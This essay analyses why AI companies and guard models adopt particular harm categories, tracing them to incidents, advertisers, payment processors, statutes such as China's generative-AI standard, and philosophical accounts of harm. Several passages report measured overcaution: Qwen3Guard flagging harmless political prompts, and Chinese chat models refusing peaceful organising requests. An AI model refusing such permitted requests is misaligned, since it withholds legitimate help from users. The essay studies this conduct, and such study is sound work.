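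The wording has the kind of detail we would expect if categories follow incidents. One rule prohibits distributing content through supposedly independent outlets to hide their common source. Another prohibits planting misleading material where search engines and AI systems look for answers, for example by creating many sites that seem to confirm one another. A committee starting from the general idea of deception might not have thought of this tactic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, presents the second rule as a new restriction on marketers, so a rule prompted partly by propaganda can also apply to commercial conduct.

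The broader category is much older than the cases. In 2023 Anthropic banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a phrase that Facebook had popularised in 2018 after Russian operatives used fake accounts to influence American politics. Anthropic seems to have inherited a category that another company had created after an incident. It then used its own incidents to reorganise the category and fill in the details. Twitter did something similar after Gamergate. It added some new prohibitions in 2015, but according to Klonick, the new rules it published that December were mostly existing policies collected in one place.

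Anthropic can also catch an operation without anyone having measured its harm. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. The new section therefore shows what Anthropic's investigators found people doing with Claude, but is much weaker evidence of how far those people succeeded.

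Anthropic's rules on elections became narrower, mostly without a scandal. In June 2024 it prohibited users from promoting any candidate, party or political position, and from lobbying officials. It later explained that it had chosen a broad ban because the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown. Users objected that the ban also prevented policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 the company limited the ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters and campaigns. Rijo reports that in 2026 it dropped the specific rule against targeting people with personalised political messages.

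Part of the section moved to the section on deceptive campaigns. The rest of the narrowing fits an account based on customers better than one based on incidents. A defender of the incident view could say that complaints from frustrated users are incidents too, much like the protests over breastfeeding photographs. That is a reasonable reading of the scholarship, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost every change to a commercial product follows a complaint.

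Misuse in this area also seems to be rare. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* reported a study of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations in the sample, involved requests that broke its election rules. But the consumer app figure is weak evidence about organised campaigns, because an operator can run hundreds of fake accounts from a handful of conversations, or connect software to Claude directly.

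**Cruelty to models.** No known incident prompted the rule against "sustained and needless" abuse of Claude. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) traces it to the company's work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. That work led Anthropic to give Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in August 2025, and this will remain the main way of enforcing the rule. Frustration, criticism, dark fiction and testing are still allowed. Anthropic has not established that Claude can be harmed by the abuse it banned, so the rule is hard to explain as a response to an incident and may instead rest on a principle.

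Anthropic gives several reasons besides incidents for revising its policy. In 2026 it wrote that it updates the policy every year in response to its models' changing capabilities and customer feedback, and mentioned misuse only afterwards. In 2025 it cited user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. It also described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. Of the five subjects in the table, only cruelty to models involves a prohibition with no counterpart in the earlier versions.

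### A category before any incident

The incident view is weakest at explaining why companies have categories for biological weapons. By the end of 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic had included biological threats in their frameworks for severe risks, and in April 2024 Meta included biological weapons in Llama Guard's category for indiscriminate weapons. Nobody had publicly documented a case in which a chatbot helped someone make such a weapon. The companies were acting on forecasts, expert advice and tests of their models' knowledge.

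Anthropic's usage policy did not explicitly ban help with CBRN weapons until its 2025 revision, but this delay does not support the view that categories follow incidents. According to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), the company added the ban a few months after introducing stricter protections with the model Claude Opus 4. It had adopted those protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make such a weapon. The misuse report of September 2026 has a section on biological misuse, but it came three years after the company first treated the subject as a severe risk.

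Earlier attacks without AI, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, surely influenced the experts the companies consulted. A defender of the view could count these attacks as incidents. But if any event in history counts, every harm on every list has an incident behind it, and the view can no longer be used to predict which categories companies will add or when.

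Some incidents produce no new category. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and the police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. The case received worldwide coverage, but OpenAI added no new label to its moderation classifier because it had already added one for violent wrongdoing three months earlier. An incident is most likely to produce a new category when no existing one covers it, so the existing list affects which events seem to call for a new rule.

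### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

Most of the evidence for this view consists of pairs of dates, and such pairs are easy to find. Suppose that notable cases of misuse come to light four times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one of them falls in the six months before any given policy update is

1 − e^(−4 × 0.5) ≈ 86%

Even if a company ignored the news and revised its policy on the same date every year, it would usually seem to be responding to some recent event.

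A change in the product can also cause both the incident and the rule. Once Claude could operate a computer, criminals had more reason to use it for intrusion and Anthropic had more reason to write detailed rules about intrusion. The intrusions and the rules would both have followed even if neither had influenced the other. More users likewise bring both more bad outcomes and more staff to write policies.

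Companies' public explanations are limited evidence of why they changed a rule. A company that cites misuse when it tightens a rule gives customers a reason they will find hard to dispute, though it may have had other motives. It also controls which incidents the public hears about. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. *But Facebook's Not a Country* describes social media companies as changing their rules both on their own initiative and under public pressure, while keeping the detailed versions secret. Outsiders who see only the final rule will struggle to tell which of these prompted the change.

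The details of the changes are better evidence, because coincidence would not produce them. Facebook's exceptions matched the particular photographs people had fought over. Anthropic's rule on networks of mutually confirming sites covers activity resembling operations the company had just described. Of the many subjects OpenAI could have added to its tests, it chose delusions and dependence, two harms that families and journalists had been reporting. In each case the incident probably influenced the content of the change as well as its timing. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's section on computer compromise, because the company's new products would have been reason enough for it.

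### Learning from accidents

Other industries also improve their safety rules after someone is hurt, and few people think worse of them for it, though the same process can look like negligence in AI companies. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it authority over a common system of air traffic control. Engineers had known that the old system was inadequate, but the collision made it politically possible to replace it.

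Incidents also provide information that foresight does not. Before 2024, a thoughtful policy team could have listed "emotional harm" but would have had trouble deciding what a tester should look for. The later cases revealed specific failures, such as agreeing with a delusion or letting safeguards weaken over a long conversation. Rules written without such cases can block a good deal of harmless work, as Anthropic's broad ban on political campaigning did for a year or more.

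The comparison with aviation also shows what AI companies lack. Independent investigators determine and publish the cause of a crash, so the airline does not decide what its own accident meant. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers, which lets the industry learn from events in which nobody was hurt. AI has public databases of incidents, but they depend heavily on what journalists and companies disclose. Aviation regulators also require extensive tests before a new airliner can carry passengers, so they do not rely on crashes alone.

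Learning from incidents works best when they are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. A released pathogen could kill very large numbers of people before anyone revised a policy, which is a good reason to have written the category for biological weapons in advance. Emotional reliance on a chatbot could make millions of people slightly lonelier, yet there may never be a single event that leads to a news story or a court case. A company that waits for one will learn only about the users who were harmed most.

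## The view that categories follow customers, advertisers and law

On this view, a harm category exists because someone with power over the company needs it. An advertiser, a card processor or a government can tell the company what to exclude before any incident occurs. Their power comes from money the company hopes to earn or penalties it hopes to avoid, and these two pressures should affect its list of categories differently.

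If a company sets its categories to protect revenue, it would likely let customers adjust them and relax a rule once allowing something is worth more to it than prohibiting it. Legal duties leave less room for this because they apply whichever customers the company has. Categories that come from law would likely be hard to switch off, use wording from statutes, change when laws take effect, and differ between countries.

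### Advertisers

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after large brands found their advertisements running beside extremist videos. Its members included advertisers, agencies and the platforms that sold them space. ISBA, the British advertisers' association, sat on the steering committee and helped develop the categories, according to its *GARM Brand Safety Floor & Sustainability Framework*.

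GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* placed content that no advertisement should support below a "floor". It divided the content above the floor in each category into high, medium and low risk, and advertisers chose how much risk to accept. For weapons, instructions for making an illegal gun fell below the floor, a gunfight in a drama was medium risk, and an educational item about guns was low risk. A film studio might accept everything above the floor, while a toymaker might avoid even the educational item.

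There were twelve categories by December 2023, when WFA published its *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023), a voluntary template for platforms to disclose what content each of their advertiser settings allowed. Several, such as hate speech and adult content, resemble AI companies' categories. But "debated sensitive social issues" has no close counterpart among OpenAI's or Meta's labels. This category makes sense only as a record of what advertisers want, since an airline may prefer not to advertise beside a sober report on abortion even if the report harms no one.

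WFA closed GARM in August 2024, days after X, formerly Twitter, sued over an alleged advertising boycott. Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* describes the alliance as shutting as soon as it faced meaningful legal scrutiny. GARM's categories are still in use. According to Geneea, a text-analysis company, the framework is now part of a content taxonomy run by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body. The publisher DPG Media still bases its own model on GARM's, according to its *Brand Suitability Controls*. Their continued use fits the view that categories follow advertisers, whose preferences did not change when GARM closed, but it fits inheritance equally well.

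Advertisers have little reason to correct a filter that blocks too much, because they lose almost nothing by skipping one article, while the publisher loses the ad income. Forrester mentions an article featuring Taylor Swift that brand-safety software marked as unsafe because it contained the word "feminism".

Advertisers had little influence over chatbots until OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from conversations on sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Its public moderation classifier has no label for politics or for health in general, so OpenAI must identify those conversations in some other way.

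### Payment companies and app stores

A site that takes card payments depends on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and on the processors that connect it to them. In December 2020 both networks stopped their customers from paying on Pornhub, according to the Associated Press' *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). Mastercard later wrote detailed rules for adult sites. According to a complaint by the ACLU (2023), an American civil liberties group, processors must register each site with Mastercard, and the sites must give Mastercard log-in access to view all content on request. Sites pass such demands on to their users. Patreon's *Payment Processors' Adult/18+ Requirements* tells creators to get written consent from everyone who appears in their adult work, because Patreon's payment partners require it.

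The best-documented case in AI is Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make. According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult material or lose the ability to take payments. In April it added several content categories "to meet the needs of payment processors" (Civitai, *From Regex to Real-Time*, 2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily excretions or diapers, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis.

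This mixture makes more sense as a list of things that a payment processor did not want to be seen handling payments for than as a list based on detectability or harm. Hypnosis is hard to recognise in a still picture, and no obvious theory of harm would group diapers with guns. Civitai had also just adopted a moderation tool that let its staff deploy a new category in hours, where the old system would have taken weeks. When categories are so quick to add, a company has less reason to resist a demand for one.

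Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) reports that the card processor left despite the concession, a day earlier than it had said it would. Civitai kept the new rules because other processors would not open talks without them. The number of people buying its virtual currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, into a separate site without adult material, where customers could pay by card. The main site still allowed adult material but did not take card payments.

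These two sites come close to a controlled comparison because the same company runs both, presumably with the same opinion of adult content, and the rules differ according to how people pay. The evidence is weaker for Civitai's ban on models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as pressure from payment processors.

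Other sites give similar accounts. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for image models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models. GamesMarket reports that Jinxxy, a marketplace for 3D characters, banned adult content after processors threatened to cut it off. According to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*, the subscription site Fansly blamed processors for classing some pictures of animal-like characters as "simulated bestiality". The processors apparently defined that category themselves, in addition to threatening the site.

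Mastercard disputes this kind of account. After the game stores Steam and Itch removed adult games in 2025, the company said it "has not evaluated any game or required restrictions". Valve, which owns Steam, replied that it had to follow its processors' rules, according to JikGuard's *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms*. Both statements could be true, because Mastercard sets general standards for processors, and a processor that fears breaking them may demand more from a store than Mastercard asked for.

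App stores can apply the same kind of pressure. Apple removed Tumblr's app in November 2018 after child abuse images appeared on the site. A few weeks later, Tumblr banned nearly all adult content, which covered far more than the material that had caused the removal.

Payment companies are under pressure too. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) describes a proposal for Visa's 2026 shareholder meeting that asked the company to report on how its systems might facilitate AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography. A harm category on a small website may therefore originate with an investor in a payment company.

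### How harm becomes a setting

Business customers seldom need to make threats, because moderation companies sell them tools that let them choose what to block. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scores text for the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers decide which levels to block. Hive, which sells moderation classifiers, advises buyers in *Text Moderation* to decide "which classes to moderate (and at what severity)". It scores sexual content, hate and violence from 0 to 3.

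The lower levels can be very broad. Hive's first level of hate includes statements that denounce slurs and statements that a group faces discrimination. A children's game might block this level to avoid arguments in its chat. A civil rights charity that chose the same setting would block many of the conversations its forum was meant for.

Buyers also decide how certain the classifier must be. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a message is harmful, that a missed harmful message costs the buyer *m*, and that blocking a harmless one costs *b*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means when

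*p* > *b* / (*b* + *m*)

If missing a harmful message is nine times as bad for a children's game as blocking a harmless one, the game should block any message with a probability of being harmful above 0.1. For a service for novelists, a mistaken block might be nine times as bad as a miss, so its threshold would be 0.9. The game would then block a message with a probability of 0.5 and the novelists' service would allow it, even if both customers agreed about what the message meant.

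This calculation includes only the buyer's own costs. An insult to someone affects it only to the extent that the person complains, leaves or sues, so a buyer can set a sensible threshold without asking how much harm the message does. The formula also assumes that classifier scores are true probabilities, which they often aren't.

Hive's yes-or-no categories include child exploitation, spam, promotions and phone numbers. A phone number isn't a harm in the usual sense, although exchanging one can lead to a scam. But an online marketplace that charges commission has a good reason to stop buyers and sellers from swapping numbers and completing the sale elsewhere. The customer view explains the phone number category better than any other view does.

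Vendors keep some control over their filters. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to get its approval before they switch off the filters on the OpenAI models it hosts. Within such limits, business customers seem to affect the filter settings more than the list of harm categories. When Google changed its default filters in 2024, it kept every category.

### When revenue favours fewer rules

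Customers can also want a company to permit more uses. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, though it still banned using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted simpler principles and mentioned national security work it considered beneficial. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military technology, and in June 2025 it won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million.

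OpenAI's October 2025 policy again prohibited developing, buying or using weapons. It also prohibited national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval", so whether such work was allowed depended partly on the customer. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the contract ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Some of its limits on military use are therefore terms of a contract with one customer.

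OpenAI changed the rule before the contracts arrived. That order is consistent with a commercial motive, but also with OpenAI's explanation that the old wording prohibited useful work such as cyber defence. Outsiders would need internal documents to tell how much the prospect of contracts mattered.

OpenAI's rules on adult content have changed less than its announcements suggested. In May 2024 the company said it was exploring whether to allow sexual material in age-appropriate settings. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. OpenAI postponed the feature, and in March 2026 it put the plan on hold without setting a new date. Erotica might have attracted subscribers but also alarmed other customers while the company faced lawsuits over harm to young users. Commercial interest can explain both the plan and the delay,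 so we can predict little from it unless we specify in advance which customers matter most.

A company can reverse a rule without removing the category it applies to. OpenAI's classifier kept its sexual label throughout this period. The company would need that label even more if it allowed erotica, because it would have to recognise the material to keep it away from children.

### Categories that copy statutes

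Customers have the least say over child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report apparent cases they find, and possessing such images is a crime in most countries. Google blocks content that endangers children regardless of what developers choose, and Hive has no severity levels for child exploitation. Both facts are more consistent with a legal duty than with a commercial preference.

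OpenAI's label for sexual content involving minors uses the same age limit as American federal law, 18, but covers different material. The federal definition of child pornography is limited to visual material, while OpenAI's label works only on text. The label therefore covers written stories that fall outside the federal definition, and OpenAI left images to other tools. The law may have made an image classifier harder to build, because engineers cannot freely collect examples that are illegal to possess.

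The British Online Safety Act of 2023 takes its list of harms directly from criminal law. It names more than 130 priority offences, which the regulator, Ofcom, sorts into 17 kinds of illegal content. Besides terrorism, hate and child abuse, these include unlawful immigration, animal cruelty and foreign interference. A company writing its own list might never think of unlawful immigration, but a service covered by the Act has to assess the risk of it. As passed, the Act applied to search services and services where users share content, so a chatbot that offered neither function could fall outside it.

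### China's rules and Qwen3Guard

China has gone further and published a list of risks specifically for generative AI. The government's Interim Measures of 2023 require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The group on "socialist core values" includes subversion and separatism alongside pornography and false information.

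Under the standard, providers should have at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each risk in the group on socialist values, and classifiers that cover all 31 risks. At least 90% of sampled output must be free of every risk. Providers must also test the model on questions about China's political system and history that it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing all political questions. However, the standard is formally a recommendation, and the American centre that translated it considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

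*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model with 31 categories in five groups, the same numbers as in the standard, and the group names are nearly the same too. The paper cites three Chinese legal texts, including the Interim Measures, as the basis for its taxonomy. Regulation almost certainly shaped this list, since such a close match is unlikely to be chance.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a harder case. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, and most of them, such as violence and self-harm, would look familiar on an American list. Another is "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the report defines as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The definition doesn't match the name, because a truthful account of a massacre could be politically sensitive but would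 not be covered. The report cites no law as the basis for its policy, only "widely recognized societal and ethical safety concerns".

Alibaba's team tested Qwen3Guard on its own set of 1,412 political prompts, which it had labelled harmful or harmless. The table gives F1 scores for these prompts and for a general safety test translated into Chinese. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3Guard marks some content as "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe.

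| Guard model | General safety prompts | Political prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70.3 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 88.0 | 88.6 |

PolyGuard performs nearly as well as Qwen3Guard on general harms but far worse on politics. Llama Guard's political score implies that it caught about 11% of the prompts Alibaba considered harmful if all its flags were correct, and somewhat more if some were wrong. Meta never gave Llama Guard a category for political sensitivity, so much of the gap probably reflects a difference in rules rather than skill.

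A test from Taiwan suggests that Qwen3Guard flags more than its definition covers. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guard models on 665 Taiwanese prompts. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless prompts, about 4%, and 18 of these concerned politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A strict reader might call an invented presidential statement false information, but Chu and colleagues found that many of the other flagged prompts were general discussions of public figures. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately judged harmlessness by Taiwanese standards.

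Other guard models use similar names for broader categories. *SingGuard* (2026) divides "Politically Sensitive Content" into five parts, and only the part on political rumours closely resembles Qwen3Guard's definition. The other four cover subversive advocacy, incitement to unrest (including illegal protests), distortion of sensitive historical events, and attacks on political figures.

Qwen3Guard may have learned its political caution from Alibaba's own Qwen chat models, which Alibaba used to label most of the training data. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of caution in ten chat models by keeping a political request the same and changing only the country. Models from Chinese developers refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. These models were also more likely to refuse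 help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

General caution would not produce that pattern, because it would apply equally to requests about any country. The pattern matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the authorities tolerate much criticism but suppress calls for collective action. Liu and colleagues also found that the models refused some criticism that did not involve organising. A provider that faces penalties for what it lets through, and few for what it blocks, has good reason to make its rule too broad.

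Even so, Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the difference between Chinese and American models, because the developers also differ in their training data, designs and alignment methods. Alibaba Cloud also helped draft the national standard, so the law is not wholly external to the companies. Chinese law probably shaped Qwen3Guard's political category, but the evidence is circumstantial and much weaker than for CHILLGuard.

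### What would show that pressure was the cause

Some companies publish reasons for their rules. Adobe states that its rules on adult content exist to protect sensitive users and comply with the law. But a company may give a reason because it is convenient. Civitai had angry users to placate, and blaming payment processors was easier than defending a ban on its merits. Its account is still convincing, mainly because its two sites have different rules.

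When a company gives no reason for a rule, the rule's wording may help identify one. Sifaoui (2025), in *Kick restricts political activity and strengthens payment controls*, examined new terms at the streaming site Kick that banned using its tools to make political donations. She linked the terms to a new European law on political advertising because their contents seemed to match. But a company may adopt a rule for its own reasons and phrase it in legal language afterwards.

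Comparing how one model responds to different kinds of claims can rule out some alternative explanations for its refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models help with influence operations, compares how often each model agrees to write ordinary political claims and claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the claims critical of China and 70% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals reflected caution about politics in general. The gap was less than ten percentage points for ten of the nineteen models. For models from two Chinese laboratories, political censorship accounted for part of the low compliance, which might otherwise have looked like good safety training.

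The most persuasive evidence would be a category that appears only where the pressure applies and disappears when it stops. Researchers could look for one by comparing a company's rules across countries before and after a law takes effect. Contracts with processors and large customers would also help, but they usually become public only through lawsuits.

This view is worst at explaining Anthropic's ban on sustained cruelty to Claude. The ban restricts paying customers, and no law required it. Anthropic may have hoped to gain a reputation for thoughtfulness, but if a better reputation counts as commercial pressure, the view can explain almost any rule.

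### Pressure as accountability

A category that comes from outside pressure can be as legitimate as one that a company chose for itself. Few people would want a handful of AI companies to decide alone what a billion users may say. Elected representatives debated the Online Safety Act in public and can amend it. A business that runs a children's game knows its players better than Microsoft does. Anthropic's users were right to object to its broad ban on political work, and the company narrowed the ban in response.

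This defence is strongest where the people affected by a rule can influence whoever demands it. Civitai's card processors are unelected and gave the site's users no hearing. Chinese law is only as accountable as the government that makes it, so a company that obeys its political rules answers to officials rather than to the citizens whose speech it blocks.

However, unaccountable pressure can protect people whom a company's customers would ignore. For years, Civitai hosted models that were used to make pornography with real women's faces. Most of these women were not its customers, unlike many of the people who made the images. Civitai banned the models only when payment processors and lawmakers pressed it.

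## The view that the lists rest on an account of harm

Strangers used pornographic models on Civitai to make sexual images with women's faces, without the women's consent. The women had grounds to object regardless of what payment processors or new laws required. On the principled view, companies create harm categories for reasons like this one. They work out what harm is, identify which harms their products could cause, and write a category for each, whether or not anyone has demanded it.

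The best evidence for this view is two categories that the other explanations don't explain well. OpenAI kept self-harm on its 2022 list although it was hard to detect, and companies listed biological weapons before any known incident. A company that started from how its product might get people killed would have listed both.

If companies work this way, each category should correspond to an injury somebody could suffer. Material that merely disgusts people should be missing from the lists, or at least have its own list.

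### Two accounts of harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the criminal law may forbid, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential definition of harm. To harm people, in Feinberg's sense, is to set back their interests and to wrong them in doing so. Interests are things people have a stake in, such as their health, money, privacy and reputation. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback but isn't harmed in this sense, because the rival has done nothing wrong. Someone who breaks a promise to you wrongs you, but doesn't harm you if the broken promise happens to leave you better off.

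Feinberg dealt with offence separately, in *Offense to Others* (1985). Offence consists of unpleasant states of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, that usually pass without damaging a person's interests. Feinberg thought offence was less serious than harm, but that the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct, depending partly on whether people could easily avoid it and whether they had consented to it. A passenger on a crowded bus can't easily get away from an obscene display, whereas a reader who buys an obscene book has little to complain about. Most chatbot users are closer to the reader, since they requested the material they received.

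A rival account leaves out wrongdoing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on what outsiders can infer about an AI system from its actions, calls it the counterfactual comparative account: a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. If *W*₁ is her well-being after the decision and *W*₀ is what it would otherwise have been, then

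harm = max(0, *W*₀ − *W*₁)

On this account the better shop does harm the shopkeeper. The account has a problem when several sources offer the same thing. Suppose a chatbot tells a poisoner how to make a poison, and the poisoner would otherwise have found the recipe with a search engine. The victim dies either way, so *W*₀ equals *W*₁ and, by this account, the chatbot's answer did no harm. If ten chatbots would all have answered, each company can truthfully say that the poisoner would have got the recipe without its chatbot.

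OpenAI makes this kind of comparison for severe risks. Its Preparedness Framework requires a risk to be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. Its moderation labels have no such test. The "illicit" label, for example, covers advice on how to shoplift, which was easy to find long before chatbots.

### Taxonomies that start from kinds of harm

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), one of the best-known academic lists, came from researchers at DeepMind, then Google's sister company. It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and automation, access and the environment. A revised version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), explains the method. The team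 held workshops to anticipate problems, then searched for gaps in literature that ranged from philosophy to news reports. The team also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so a risk could join the list before any incident, as the principled view requires.

However, the six areas mostly describe how a harm comes about rather than which interest it damages. Privacy violations appear in two of them because a model can leak private information from its training data or coax a user into revealing it. Weidinger and colleagues arranged the areas this way because knowing where a harm originates can suggest a remedy. For example, better curation of the training data would help prevent leaks but would not stop a model from coaxing information out of users.

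Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, started from what other researchers had written. They found 85 articles in a computing database, added 125 other sources and excluded 38, which left 172. Two researchers recorded every description of harm, and the team sorted the descriptions into five types:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing a social group
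- allocative harms, such as wrongly denying people jobs or housing
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, such as online stalking
- harms to society as a whole, such as misinformation

Where several terms overlapped, the team generally adopted the one researchers cited most. The result is therefore a map of existing opinion, much of it inherited, and was not derived from a definition of harm. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views and leave out community advocacy. They also warn that people who rely on a list may stop imagining harms that aren't on it.

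Anthropic's version is closest to a working product. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its policy staff consider five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. They use these as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, and they also consider how likely and how widespread a misuse is. Plushcap's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, a summary of Anthropic's original post, adds several factors, including how long a harm lasts and how feasible it is to mitigate. *Building safeguards for Claude* does not explain how Anthropic chose the five dimensions.

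Anthropic's classifiers detect violations of the usage policy rather than sorting conversations by these dimensions. The dimensions helped staff write that policy, so they influence the classifiers indirectly. Anthropic also names its severe risks by threat, such as cyber offence or harmful manipulation, according to its *Voluntary commitments*.

The two academic taxonomies seem to have had even less influence on public label sets. Eight of the eleven people who wrote the Shelby paper gave Google as an affiliation, and DeepMind became part of Google in 2023. But of the four categories in the Gemini settings that Google launched that December, only hate speech appears in the name of any of DeepMind's six areas or the Shelby paper's five types. The taxonomies have been more useful to other researchers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, started from the DeepMind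 taxonomy, partly because it was widely cited.

Part of the reason is that many of these harms can't be seen in a single text. A classifier can't tell from one answer that a model works worse in Javanese than in English, or that the answer distressed a reader. Labels based on kinds of harm may suit AI agents better, because a monitor can sometimes observe the consequences of an agent's actions, such as a deleted database, in the agent's records. *AgentDoG* (2026), a research framework for monitoring agents, has separate categories for physical, psychological and reputational harm, among others.

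### Whose interests OpenAI's categories protect

OpenAI's five top-level categories from 2022 look like a list of harms. The table shows who could suffer a setback in each category and how, then gives an example that might fall in the category without harming anyone.

| Category | Who could be harmed | How | Example that may harm nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Children; real people depicted without consent | A child reads it, or someone circulates it | Erotica that an adult asked for |
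| Hate | Members of the group | Readers act on it, or members withdraw from places where they meet it | A bigot's speech in a play |
| Violence | The person threatened | Someone carries out the threat, or the person lives in fear of it | A gory battle in a novel |
| Self-harm | The user or another reader | Encouragement makes an attempt more likely | A graphic passage in a memoir |
| Harassment | A particular person | Someone sends it to them, perhaps repeatedly | An insult in a comedy sketch |

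In every row, the harm depends on how people use the text or react to it. A moderation classifier receives only the text, so a category first defined by an injury comes to cover writing that sometimes leads to that injury. Weidinger and colleagues give a similar example of a factual statement that can be sex education in one setting and profane in another.

The violence category includes both texts that harm people and texts that don't. A threat damages the recipient's interest in safety even if nobody carries it out, because fear can change where people go and whom they trust. A battle scene may disgust some readers, but it damages nobody's interests. Feinberg would have classed the threat as harm and the scene as offence at most. OpenAI put both under violence and gave the most graphic material its own level, which sorts texts by how vivid they are rather than by whether they endanger anyone.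 The label it later added for threatening harassment is closer to Feinberg's distinction.

Self-harm is a stronger case for the principled view, but Feinberg's account of harm supports a narrower category than the counterfactual account does. Feinberg held that people who freely accept a risk are not wronged by it, and in *Harm to Self* (1986) he defended interference mainly where a choice is not truly voluntary. That may well describe the choices of someone in a suicidal crisis, but it may not describe those of a healthy adult who asks for help with a punishing diet. On the counterfactual account, the diet is a harm if it leaves the person worse off, even if they chose it freely.

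The principled view explains sexual content worse than any other category. Inheritance and customers' preferences explain it better. Sexual content is one of the two most stable categories on companies' lists, but an adult who requests erotica has consented to it, and a purely fictional story need not set back anyone else's interests. If the category existed to protect children and unwilling readers, as a defender could say, we would expect companies to define it by audience, but OpenAI's general label applies regardless of who is reading.

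### Harm, offence, crime and embarrassment on one list

Some lists combine several reasons for blocking content under a single name. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts sixteen categories under "Safety Harms and Toxicity" and describes them all as posing direct physical, psychological or societal harm. Self-harm fits that description, but profanity is usually a matter of offence, and "non-violent crime" depends on what the law forbids, which includes some acts that hurt nobody. Another group covers unauthorised legal, financial and medical advice. The word "unauthorised" suggests a concern with who may give the advice as well as with its quality.

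Damage to a company's reputation is harder to classify. *Understanding AI Harms*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts it as a harm. Feinberg could agree if someone had spread lies about the company. But if a bank's own chatbot swears at a customer, the bank may lose business without anyone having wronged it. That risk is a good commercial reason to block swearing. Lists that mix such commercial risks with harms become misleading when someone turns them into a single safety score, because a chatbot that often swears could then get the same score as one that occasionally encourages suicide.

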